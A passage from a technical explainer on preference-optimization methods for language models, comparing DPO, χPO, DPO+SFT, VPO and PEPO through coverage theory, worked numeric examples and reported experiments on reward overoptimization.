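$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\phi(y)^\top \Sigma^{-1}\phi(y)\big], \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\phi(y)\phi(y)^\top\big],$$

where $\phi(y)$ is the feature vector of response $y$ and $\mu$ is the data source. If the data contain the first two responses equally often, a policy that always gives the third has a coefficient of 10 by this measure. Its probability ratio with respect to the data is infinite.

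A simulation gave the same result. Song and colleagues described 100 responses with 16 features and generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50. In a second simulation, the responses shared no features, and DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses even though the data contained no information about their rewards.

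Real language models are somewhere between these cases. They generalise between similar responses, but Razin and colleagues' work on likelihood displacement shows that the models' representations can also shift probability to the wrong responses. No one has a reliable coefficient of this kind for a large language model, whose features change during training.

### Coverage from pre-training

A preference data set can only contain good responses if some model writes them. Chen and colleagues explain how pre-training makes a model likely to do so. Next-token prediction maximises the total log-probability of the training text. If a model makes an example $N$ times less probable than the true source does, its log-probability for that example is $\log N$ lower. A model that does this on many examples cannot have the highest total.

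In the simplest case that Chen and colleagues consider, the source produces a particular response with a small probability $p$. With $p = 0.001$ and 500 training examples, there is a 61% chance that the response never appears. If it never appears, the best-fitting model gives it zero probability, which makes the KL divergence from source to model infinite even though the model misses only 0.1% of what the source produces. More generally, Chen and colleagues prove bounds on the coverage profile that do not explicitly depend on text length, whereas the KL divergence can grow in proportion to it.

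Models trained on a graph reasoning task showed both effects. Longer sequences raised the final KL divergence but not the coverage profile. In some runs, coverage got worse late in training while the KL divergence was still improving, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not the best starting point for best-of-$n$ sampling.

The theory assumes that the model can represent the source exactly and that prompts have the same distribution before and after fine-tuning. Its result that coverage is necessary and sufficient applies to best-of-$n$ sampling, not to DPO. A model can also learn from pre-training only what the text contains. If it covers the source well, it will probably produce correct answers when 10% of the source's answers are correct, but not when none are.

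Pre-training can therefore provide the coverage of good responses that a single-policy guarantee needs. It cannot be expected to provide global coverage, because a better language model gives less probability to nonsense, which makes $C_{\text{glo}}$ larger.

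## Replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty

DPO has no single-policy guarantee, but Huang and colleagues designed a variant that does, called chi-squared preference optimization (χPO). It replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with a function that grows much faster, which heavily penalizes a policy for turning a rare response into a common one. The change takes one line of code, but the guarantee depends on assumptions that a real language model may not meet.

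### A penalty that measures coverage

The chi-squared divergence is half the average squared distance of the probability ratio from one:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right] = \frac{C^\pi-1}{2}.$$

The second equality follows from expanding the square, since under the reference policy the ratio averages one and its square averages $C^\pi$, the coverage coefficient when the data come from the reference policy. Penalising this divergence is therefore the same as penalising poor coverage.

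The earlier data source answers with A half the time and with B one time in 200. A policy that always gives A has a chi-squared divergence of 0.5 and a KL divergence of 0.7. For a policy that always gives B, the values are 99.5 and 5.3.

The coverage coefficient also limits the average reward error on a policy's responses. Let $s$ be the root mean squared error of an estimated reward on the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error on the responses of another policy $\pi$ is at most $s\sqrt{C^\pi}$. With $s = 0.1$, the bound is 0.14 for the policy that always gives A and 1.4 for the one that always gives B. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the estimate for A is still useful, but the bound for B exceeds the whole range, so that estimate may be worthless. No similar bound holds for KL, which can be small even when the coefficient is very large.

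### From the penalty to the loss

The derivation follows the one for DPO with a more general penalty. For a single prompt, we maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right),$$

where $f$ is convex. Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that probabilities sum to one, gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right) + \lambda(x).$$

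The term $\lambda(x)$ is the same for every response, so it cancels from reward differences just as $\beta\log Z(x)$ did. Choosing $f(z) = z\log z$ gives the KL penalty and recovers DPO.

The chi-squared penalty alone has $f(z) = \frac12(z-1)^2$, and the derivation can fail because the best policy may give a response zero probability, where the derivative need not be zero. Suppose a prompt has two responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and $\beta = 0.1$. Once the reward gap reaches 0.2, the best policy always gives the better response. Gaps of 0.2 and 5 therefore lead to the same policy, so the policy doesn't determine the reward, and no policy could represent a preference stronger than 55% to 45%.

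Huang and colleagues therefore keep the KL penalty and add the chi-squared penalty to it:

$$f(z) = \tfrac12(z-1)^2 + z\log z, \qquad \phi(z) = f'(z) = z+\log z.$$

As $z$ approaches zero, $\log z$ falls without limit, so the best policy gives every response a nonzero probability. The KL term has no other role in the theory. Setting its weight to any positive fraction of the chi-squared weight changes the guarantee by only a small constant factor.

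Let $z_w$ and $z_l$ be the ratios of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's for the preferred and the rejected response. Putting $\phi$ in place of the logarithm gives the χPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\big[\beta\phi(z_w)-\beta\phi(z_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and $\mathrm{clip}_{2R}$ limits the implicit reward difference to between $-2R$ and $2R$. True reward differences never exceed $R$ in size, so the clip never removes a correct value. Without it, a few very large ratios could dominate the error of the fit. With the clip, unlike in DPO, a pair stops influencing training once its implicit reward difference passes $2R$.

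The new function reduces how far the best policy can raise a response's probability above its reference value. The largest possible ratio of the two probabilities is about $e^{R/\beta}$ under a KL penalty and about $1+R/\beta$, up to a constant factor, under the mixed penalty. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these expressions equal 22,026 and 11. Both penalties allow the policy to make a response about $e^{R/\beta}$ times less likely, so χPO restricts increases much more than decreases.

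In the coverage section, a reward model overrated a bad response that the reference policy wrote once in 10,000 times, and the KL-penalised policy then gave it 69% of the time. With the same mistaken reward and the same $\beta$, a policy trained with the mixed penalty gives it only about 0.09% of the time. But χPO would give the response just as rarely if the high reward were correct.

### The guarantee

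The main theorem of Huang and colleagues makes three assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between 0 and $R$, and the reference policy wrote both responses in every pair.
- The set $\Pi$ of candidate policies contains the best policy for the true reward under the mixed penalty.
- For every candidate policy, the implicit rewards $\beta\phi(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of any two responses to the same prompt differ by at most $V$.

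Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every comparison policy $\pi^\circ$ at once, up to constant factors:

$$J(\pi^\circ)-J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; Ve^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\circ}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; \beta\, C^{\pi^\circ} \;+\; \frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{V^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The term $\beta C^{\pi^\circ}$ is the bias from keeping the policy close to the reference policy. The term with $1/\beta$ is the overoptimization error, which grows as the penalty weakens. If $\beta$ balances the two, the whole bound is proportional to $\sqrt{C^{\pi^\circ}/n}$ and does not depend on the coverage of other policies. The number of comparisons needed to guarantee a given error therefore grows in proportion to $C^{\pi^\circ}$.

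A useful comparison policy is best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the truly best one. It makes no response more than $N$ times as likely as under the reference policy, so its coefficient is at most $N$. The number of comparisons needed to match it therefore grows no faster than $N$, even if the model could also have learned to write nonsense.

The proof has five steps. Constant factors are left out here.

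1. χPO fits the implicit reward $\hat r = \beta\phi(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ by maximum likelihood, as ordinary reward modelling does. Its root mean squared error $s$ on reward gaps between the reference policy's responses therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.
2. The trained policy $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for its own implicit reward under the mixed penalty, because it satisfies the optimality condition by construction. Its estimated reward minus the penalty is therefore at least as high as that of $\pi^\circ$.
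3. It follows that the true shortfall is at most the amount by which this penalised estimate undervalues $\pi^\circ$, plus the amount by which it overvalues $\hat\pi$.
4. The estimate undervalues $\pi^\circ$ by at most $s\sqrt{C^{\pi^\circ}} + \beta C^{\pi^\circ}$, the possible reward error plus the penalty itself.
5. The estimate overvalues $\hat\pi$ by at most $s\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}} - \frac{\beta}{2}C^{\hat\pi}$. Whatever the value of $C^{\hat\pi}$, this is never more than $s^2/(2\beta)$.

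The last step removes the trained policy's coverage, $C^{\hat\pi}$, from the bound. The penalty grows in proportion to $C^{\hat\pi}$ and the possible error only in proportion to $\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}$, so the penalty exceeds the error once $C^{\hat\pi}$ is large enough. In this sense, the chi-squared penalty makes χPO pessimistic. The step fails with a KL penalty because $C^{\hat\pi}$ can be extremely large while the KL divergence stays small.

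### Limits of the guarantee

The best $\beta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\,C^{\pi^\circ}}$, so it depends on which policy we want to match. A better policy may also be less well covered, and weighing quality against coverage requires the true rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that, for candidate policies built from a set of bounded reward functions, some value of $\beta$ gives the good rate against all comparison policies at once, but they concede that it is unclear how to find that value from data. A developer who sets $\beta$ without knowing it can still get a guarantee, but the number of comparisons needed then grows with the square of the coefficient. Matching B instead of A would take 10,000 times as many comparisons, rather than the 100 times as many needed with the best $\beta$.

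The number of comparisons also grows as $e^{4R}$, because near-unanimous preferences reveal little about the size of a reward gap. A few dozen comparisons can tell a gap of 0 from a gap of 1, but telling a gap of 5 from a gap of 6 takes thousands, since the better response wins 99.3% of the time in one case and 99.8% in the other. Huang and colleagues regard this exponential growth as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, more cautiously describe it as conjectured to be unavoidable with offline data. The bound for their own method grows as $e^R$, but it applies only to finite sets of prompts and responses treated separately, so the right exponent remains open.

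The theorem is informative only about how the required number of comparisons scales, because its constants are too large to predict the number itself. Even with only two candidate policies, $R = 1$, $V = 2$ and $C^{\pi^\circ} = 2$, the explicit version of the bound requires about 750 million comparisons for a shortfall of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence.

The assumption about $V$ matters more than it may seem. Like the DPO loss, the χPO loss depends only on recorded responses. If the data contain two evenly matched responses, the loss can be at its minimum even when an unrecorded third response has taken nearly all the probability. If the reference policy gives that third response a probability of $10^{-20}$, its implicit reward is around $10^{19}$ at $\beta = 0.1$, and $V$ must be at least about that large. The theorem therefore becomes vacuous if the candidate set contains such a policy,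 and does not guarantee that χPO avoids it.

Huang and colleagues suggest controlling $V$ by clipping, but their appendix acknowledges that enforcing a bound may be impractical, because it means checking every pair of responses for every policy. They also analyse a two-stage alternative, χ²-RLHF, which doesn't need $V$. It fits a reward model with bounded outputs and then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\hat r(x,y) - \beta\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\eta\,\pi(y\mid x)}\right].$$

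The small constant $\eta$ keeps the penalised ratio below $1/\eta$, so a few extreme responses can't dominate the estimate. This method has a similar single-policy guarantee, but it is more complex than DPO because it requires a separate reward model and, in practice, a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO.

### An example with two rare responses

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses. With $n = 100$ comparisons, the reference policy gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses 0.5% of the time, and a common poor response the remaining 49%. The learner knows that the safe response has a reward of 0.5 and the common poor one 0. It also knows that one rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but not which is which.

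A hundred comparisons contain 200 responses, so the chance that neither rare response appears is $0.99^{200}$, about 13%. The data then fit both possibilities equally well. Suppose the learner picks the wrong one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policies for the mistaken reward are as follows:

| Response | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference policy | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 93% |
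| Rare and good | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.003% | 0.04% |
| Rare and bad | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 60% | 3% |
| Common and poor | 0 | 0 | 49% | 0.3% | 4% |
| **Average true reward** | | | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

DPO multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ before normalising. The safe response gets a weight of $0.5\,e^5 \approx 74$ and the bad one $0.005\,e^{10} \approx 110$, so the bad one ends up more likely despite its much lower reference probability. For χPO, we solve $z+\log z = \hat r/\beta - c$ for each response, where $z$ is the ratio of its new probability to its reference probability, and choose $c$ so that the new probabilities sum to one. This ratio is 1.9 for the safe response and 5.7 for the bad one. Both methods use the same estimated rewards and differ only in how they convert them to probabilities.

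DPO ends up worse than the reference policy, even though the data were good enough to support the safe response. The method is therefore at fault, and using the same comparisons more cautiously avoids most of the loss. The example also reproduces likelihood displacement, because DPO lowers the probability of both recorded responses, including the better one, and moves that probability to a response that nobody compared.

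This result depends on the learner guessing wrong. Huang and colleagues assume that ties break adversarially, in whichever way does the most harm. If the learner guesses correctly, DPO gives the good response 60% of the time and achieves an average reward of 0.80, while χPO achieves only 0.50. If a fair coin decides the tie, DPO averages 0.50 across the two outcomes and χPO averages 0.48. DPO is therefore no worse on average here, but its reward depends more on the guess, and a worst-case guarantee reflects only the wrong guess.

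Maximum likelihood can also select the wrong reward without adversarial tie-breaking. This happens if the data contain a single comparison between the bad response and the safe one and the bad one wins, which it does 38% of the time.

The shortfall also depends on $\beta$. With the mistaken reward, the DPO policy falls short of the safe response by 0.30 at $\beta = 0.1$ but only about 0.08 at $\beta = 0.22$. χPO's shortfall is smaller still, about 0.02 at $\beta = 0.07$. But if DPO's $\beta$ is set to $1/\log n$, its shortfall also shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ here, so this four-response example alone does not prove that DPO is fundamentally slower.

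Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which the safe response is only slightly better than the rest. A large $\beta$ protects DPO on the original prompt but stops it from exploiting the small advantage on the new one. No single $\beta$ works for both prompts, and with constant probability DPO's shortfall is at least a constant divided by $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Halving such a shortfall requires squaring $n$, while χPO needs only about four times as many comparisons. Adding a supervised loss to DPO does not remove the problem in this construction.

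### The summarisation test

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the TL;DR summarisation data, starting from a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. They trained on about 93,000 pairs with three random seeds, then used GPT-4o to compare the resulting summaries with those in the data set for 512 posts. The table gives win rates with standard errors.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
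| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% (2.1) | 56.5% (1.3) |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% (0.8) | 56.1% (0.6) |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% (0.7) | 48.0% (1.6) |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% (3.9) | 50.6% (1.6) |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% (1.5) | 52.8% (2.3) |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% (0.2) | 51.6% (0.8) |

χPO was far more robust to long training and a weak penalty. At $\beta = 0.005$, DPO collapsed while χPO still won about half of its comparisons. But χPO did not prevent overoptimization altogether. At $\beta = 0.05$, its win rate fell by 8.5 points between one epoch and four. Nor did it clearly raise the best attainable quality, because the best results of the two methods differ by only 0.7 points, well within the noise.

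As with IPO and HyPO, a comparison at equal $\beta$ favours the method with the stronger penalty. χPO adds a chi-squared term to the same KL term, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference. DPO with a larger $\beta$ might also have avoided degrading over four epochs. The experiment shows that χPO is less sensitive than DPO to a badly chosen $\beta$, but not that it beats a well-tuned DPO.

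The tested loss also differed from the one in the theorem. Large probability ratios made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues used $z^\alpha+\gamma\log z$ and searched over two values each of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the chi-squared penalty, while $\alpha = \frac14$ gives a weaker one that is still stronger than KL. The published settings list $\alpha$ as 1.25 and 2, but these appear to be values of $1+\alpha$. If so, only one of the six χPO results in the table, the one for two epochs at $\beta = 0.05$, used the chi-squared penalty. Huang and colleagues say that the weaker penalties also have single-policy guarantees, with slower rates, but they do not write out the proof. The experiment is therefore better evidence for penalties stronger than KL in general than for the chi-squared penalty in particular.

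### Tests on larger models

Barla and colleagues later tested χPO on two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, as a baseline for their own method, PEPO. They trained small sets of added weights on UltraFeedback, then used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to judge each trained model's responses to 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts against the starting model's. At its best epoch, χPO won 70.7% of comparisons on Llama 3.1 and 82.8% on Mistral. PEPO won 76.1% and 87.2%.

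These results show that χPO can improve models several times larger than the Pythia model. They don't show whether it beats DPO, because the comparison has no DPO result. Choosing the best epoch for each method also hides any later decline. The experiment used one random seed and fixed χPO settings, without the search over settings that Huang and colleagues found useful.

UltraFeedback also breaks χPO's assumption that the responses come from the reference policy, since a mixture of other models wrote them. Barla and colleagues examined this separately in a simulation with three responses, of which the second is best. The data source gave them 4%, 93% and 3% of the time, respectively. When the reference policy was the same as the data source, χPO outperformed DPO. In another run, the reference policy gave the third response 99.95% of the time and each of the others 0.025%. χPO then failed,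 even though the data contained plenty of evidence about the best response.

χPO failed in this simulation because its penalty measures distance from the reference policy, not from the data. A policy that always gives the best response has a coverage coefficient of 4,000 under the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.001$, the chi-squared penalty on that policy is about 2, while the gain in reward over the other responses is only 0.5. Even with the exact rewards, χPO would give the best response only about 12% of the time. The mismatch between the reference policy and the data is extreme by design here, but some mismatch is common in public preference data. Developers who use such data can't assume that χPO is cautious about the responses the data covers poorly.

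### When KL control is enough

Huang and colleagues argue that KL regularisation is too weak, but Song and colleagues prove that two-stage RLHF with a KL penalty succeeds under local coverage. The results are consistent because the local coverage assumption excludes the cases in which KL is too weak.

In the four-response example, a two-stage method with the same mistaken reward and $\beta = 0.1$ would return the DPO policy, which puts 60% of its probability on the bad response. Its KL divergence is about 2.7, far below the limit of 20 that the theorem of Song and colleagues gives for rewards of this size, so measuring the divergence on fresh samples would give little warning. The DPO policy's coverage coefficient is about 71, compared with 1.9 for the χPO policy.

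Local coverage holds in this example, but with a large constant. A policy that always gives one of the rare responses has a KL divergence of $\log 200$, about 5.3. This is well within the limit, so the constant must be at least 200, or at least $2n$ for general $n$. The error bound is proportional to this constant divided by $\sqrt n$, so it grows with the data set, and the theorem, though still true, gives no useful guarantee here.

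KL control is therefore enough when the data cover every policy within the KL limit reasonably well. When a policy within that limit relies on responses that the data barely contain, a penalty on the ratio itself offers protection that KL does not. Fresh samples from the policy address a separate problem, which is that neither χPO nor DPO accounts for responses missing from the data. In principle, χ²-RLHF addresses both problems because it applies the stronger penalty to the policy's own samples. Huang and colleagues analysed χ²-RLHF but tested only χPO.

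### Preferences that no single reward explains

All these guarantees assume that each response has a reward and that preferences depend only on the difference between two responses' rewards. Real preferences may be inconsistent with any reward. For instance, a group of people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if different people care about different qualities.

Without rewards to define the best response, Huang and colleagues use the minimax winner, the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. They measure how far a policy $\hat\pi$ falls short by its duality gap, which is twice the largest margin by which any other policy beats it. The margin is the opponent's chance of winning minus its chance of losing.

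They prove that no algorithm can achieve a single-policy guarantee in this setting. The proof uses two problems that differ only in their preferences. In both, the data cover a minimax winner well, with no probability ratio above 2. Yet for any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the expected duality gap is at least $\frac18$ in one of the two problems, even if the algorithm knows that the correct preference model is one of two.

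A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the data source gives A and B half the time each and never gives C, and people are evenly split between A and B. In one world, A beats C 75% of the time and C always beats B. The minimax winner is the policy that always gives A, since nothing beats A. In the other world, A and B swap roles, so the winner always gives B. The data look the same in both worlds, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. The policy with the best worst case gives each response a third of the time, but in either world some opponent still beats it 58% of the time, which makes its duality gap $\frac13$.

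The Bradley-Terry model rules this case out. Under that model, an even split between A and B means they have equal rewards, so they must do equally well against C. The algorithm can then ignore C and still match the best covered policy. Without the model, how good A is depends on how it fares against responses missing from the data, and no penalty can supply that information.

Huang and colleagues also show that an iterative version of χPO works under a stronger coverage condition. The method first fits a preference model to the comparisons. It then updates the policy repeatedly, each time using the estimated preference over a response from the current policy as the reward. It returns an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. The condition is that whenever some policy beats this mixture, a well-covered policy beats it by nearly as much. The small case fails this condition because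 C is the only response that beats B in one world and A in the other, and the data never contain C. The condition is still much weaker than covering every policy, but a developer cannot check it from the recorded comparisons alone.

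## Other ways to make DPO cautious

χPO makes DPO cautious by strengthening the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Other methods leave the penalty alone and add a supervised loss, require several models to agree, or adjust the influence of each pair. None of them clearly dominates the others. The best theory covers either a simplified version of the method or a setting far from text, so the experiments have to carry much of the argument.

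### A supervised loss derived from a game

The simplest of these methods, DPO+SFT, adds the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred responses to the DPO loss. Developers used combinations like this before anyone had a theory of why they should help. The earlier example, with two evenly matched responses and a third that nobody compared, shows one benefit. The policies $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and $(0.001, 0.001, 0.998)$ have the same DPO loss. But each recorded response was preferred once, so the average supervised loss is 0.69 for the first policy and 6.9 for the second. Any positive weight on the supervised loss therefore gives the first policy a lower combined loss.

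Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive the same loss from a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner picks a policy $\pi$. The adversary then picks a reward function $r$ that makes the policy look as bad as possible, but pays a price for any reward that fits the comparisons poorly:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)\big] - \eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}.$$

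Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the usual reward-model loss on the comparisons, and $\eta$ sets the adversary's weight on lowering the policy's reward relative to fitting the data. The objective includes the baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ because comparisons determine only differences between rewards. The adversary cannot lower the reward of a well-covered response much without raising $\mathcal{L}(r)$, but it can lower the reward of a response that appears in no comparison without raising the loss. The best policy therefore avoids relying on such uncompared responses, as pessimism requires.

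Nobody could solve this game directly for a language model. The derivation turns it into a practical loss in four steps:

1. Exchange the maximum and the minimum, so that the adversary picks the reward first and the learner responds. This is the step that needs an extra assumption.
2. Solve the learner's problem. For a fixed reward, the best policy $\pi_r$ is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, and its average reward minus the KL penalty is $\beta\log Z(x)$.
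3. Write the reward in terms of that policy, as in DPO. What remains of the game term is $-r(x,y_0)+\beta\log Z(x)$, which equals $-\beta\log \pi_r(y_0\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)$.
4. Drop the part that depends only on the reference policy, and put the trainable policy in place of $\pi_r$.

The result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y_0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big].$$

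If the baseline policy is the distribution of preferred responses, the second term is the supervised loss. Liu and colleagues point out that this term changes the direction of the gradient, which $\beta$ cannot do. Changing $\beta$ in DPO only rescales each pair's gradient, which always pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down by the same amount. The supervised term pushes up the preferred response without acting on the rejected one. In their experiments $\eta$ was 0.005, so the supervised gradient on a preferred response exceeds the DPO gradient only once the model ranks that pair correctly with more than 99.5% confidence. The extra term therefore mainly limits further DPO training on pairs the model has already learned.

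Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, reach the same kind of loss by another route. They fit the reward model as usual but penalise any reward function under which some policy could achieve a very high value. A reward that promises a great deal is more likely to be an overestimate, so among rewards that fit the comparisons about equally well, they choose a modest one. Because comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, they fix it by requiring the average reward under a "calibration" policy to be zero, which plays the role of $\pi_{\text{base}}$. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, the additional term is the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, up to a constant. (When a developer can collect new comparisons during training, the sign of the term reverses.)

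### What the guarantee covers

Liu and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for the original game. With suitable $\eta$ and $\beta$, and up to constant factors, the shortfall against any comparison policy $\pi^\circ$ is at most

$$\frac{e^{2R}\,(K^2+1)\sqrt{\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi^\circ\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sqrt n},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ measures the size of the set of candidate rewards and $R$ is the largest possible reward. The coefficient $K$ compares two errors of a candidate reward: its average error on the gap between a response from $\pi^\circ$ and one from the baseline, divided by its root mean squared error on recorded pairs. It is the largest such ratio over all the candidates.

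This coefficient is less strict than a probability ratio, because it counts only errors that some candidate reward could make. If both responses in each pair come independently from the data source, any given response is at most twice as likely to be the preferred one as it is to come up in a single draw. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives $K^2 \le 2C^{\pi^\circ}$, where $C^{\pi^\circ}$ is the coverage coefficient. The number of comparisons needed thus grows at most as the square of the coverage coefficient, as it does for χPO when the developer sets $\beta$ without knowing that coefficient. Barla and colleagues quote a fourth power in their main comparison of the methods but a square in a footnote, and the square is the better reading of the theorem.

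Cen and colleagues prove a bound for rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features. The bound also shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, but it contains a factor $\kappa_{\mathcal{D}}$ that depends on how far the trained policy's average features lie from those of the calibration policy, measured relative to what the data cover. Barla and colleagues object that this is not a single-policy guarantee, since nobody knows in advance which policy training will return. The objection seems right, because Cen and colleagues' general limit on $\kappa_{\mathcal{D}}$ depends on the least-covered direction in feature space. If the data miss one direction entirely, that limit grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound becomes useless.

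### The exchange that fails

Liu and colleagues prove their guarantee for the game in which the learner moves first. To extend it to the loss that developers would use, they need the exchange in step 1 to be exact. They prove that the exchange is exact if the set of candidate rewards is compact and the game is "convex-like" in the reward. The second condition holds when any average of two candidate rewards is also a candidate, as with linear reward models. Huang and colleagues object that this convexity assumption is non-standard, and that without convexity of the reward or policy class, DPO+SFT has no single-policy guarantee.

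The four-response example from the section on χPO shows what goes wrong. The data support a safe response. Of two rare responses, one is excellent and the other is bad, but the learner does not know which is which. Suppose neither rare response appears in the data and the learner has just two candidate rewards, one for each possibility.

If the learner moves first, it must choose a policy that does well under both rewards. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best choice gives the safe response 97% of the time and each rare response about 1% of the time. If the adversary moves first, it must pick one of the two rewards, and the learner's best reply gives the supposedly excellent response 60% of the time. DPO+SFT solves this second version. Both candidate policies give exactly the same probabilities to the recorded responses, so their DPO and supervised losses are equal, and no weight on the supervised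 term can favor one over the other. If the learner picks the wrong one, it gets the same bad policy as plain DPO.

Adding the average of the two rewards to the candidates removes the problem. Under the average, both rare responses have an estimated reward of 0.5, and the corresponding policy gives the safe response 97% of the time, while the other two policies give it 40% of the time. The supervised loss is much lower for the cautious policy, and the learner's average true reward is about 0.50, compared with 0.20 after a wrong guess by DPO.

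For a language model, averaging two implicit rewards means taking the geometric mean of the two policies' probabilities for each complete response and then normalising. There is no reason to expect a network of fixed size to represent the result exactly. A large network might come close enough for the guarantee to hold approximately, but nobody has shown this. The supervised term still counteracts DPO's failure of moving probability away from recorded responses as a whole, but it cannot reliably stop the policy from overrating a particular rare response.

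### How much the supervised loss helps in practice

Liu and colleagues tested DPO+SFT on two models with about 7 billion parameters. They trained a Mistral model on UltraFeedback and a Gemma model on a smaller mixture of public preference data. They kept all other settings, including $\beta$, the same for DPO and DPO+SFT.

| Model and measure | Before preference training | DPO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
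| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 7.2% | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Gemma 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 8.4% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 7B, MT-Bench | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for length. DPO+SFT did better in every row, but only the first gap on AlpacaEval 2 is large enough to matter. GPT-4 also compared the models on 150 held-out prompts and chose DPO+SFT over DPO 56% of the time for Mistral and 54% for Gemma. With so few prompts, the standard error is about four points, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

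Liu and colleagues also show that DPO+SFT keeps the log-probability of preferred responses much higher during training, and take this as evidence that it reduces overoptimization. This inference needs caution because the supervised term directly maximises this log-probability, so it would rise whether or not the responses got better. In the Pythia experiments, summaries also improved while preferred responses lost some probability. A better test would plot quality against KL divergence for both methods, with $\beta$ tuned for each.

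Cen and colleagues tuned both their method and its competitors. They trained two Llama 2 chat models and Flan-T5-XL on multiple-choice science questions, pairing each correct answer with each wrong one, and report that their method did better than DPO and IPO. But these questions have only a few possible answers, so the policy has little room to drift to responses outside the data.

The supervised loss adds little computation, because it needs no extra sampling and the policy already computes the probability of each preferred response. A developer who sees preferred responses losing probability has good reason to try it, but should expect modest gains and not protection against every kind of overoptimization.

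### When the data source is unknown

The responses in public preference data often come from models other than the one being trained. In UltraFeedback, each prompt has four responses from a varied pool of models, including proprietary ones such as GPT-4. The widely used version of the data set keeps the response that GPT-4 scored highest and one of the others. A developer training a smaller model on these pairs cannot know how probable each response was under the model that wrote it.

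This is a problem for any method that uses those probabilities to determine which rewards are reliable. χPO, for example, can fail when the reference policy differs from the data source, as it did in the three-response simulation.

Barla and colleagues argue that DPO+SFT has the same weakness, because its theorem assumes a baseline policy that the data cover well. This seems too harsh, since the preferred responses in the data set are such a baseline by construction, and the loss needs only samples of them, not their probabilities. An unusual data source does weaken the guarantee, because the bound includes the KL divergence between the comparison policy and the reference policy, but convexity is a more serious obstacle.

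### PEPO: an ensemble that must agree

Barla and colleagues' PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization) estimates uncertainty from disagreement between models, so it needs no probabilities from the data source. The developer divides the comparisons into $L$ disjoint parts and trains one policy on each. The policies share one frozen network, and each has its own adapter, a small set of added weights equal to about 0.5% to 1.5% of the model's parameters.

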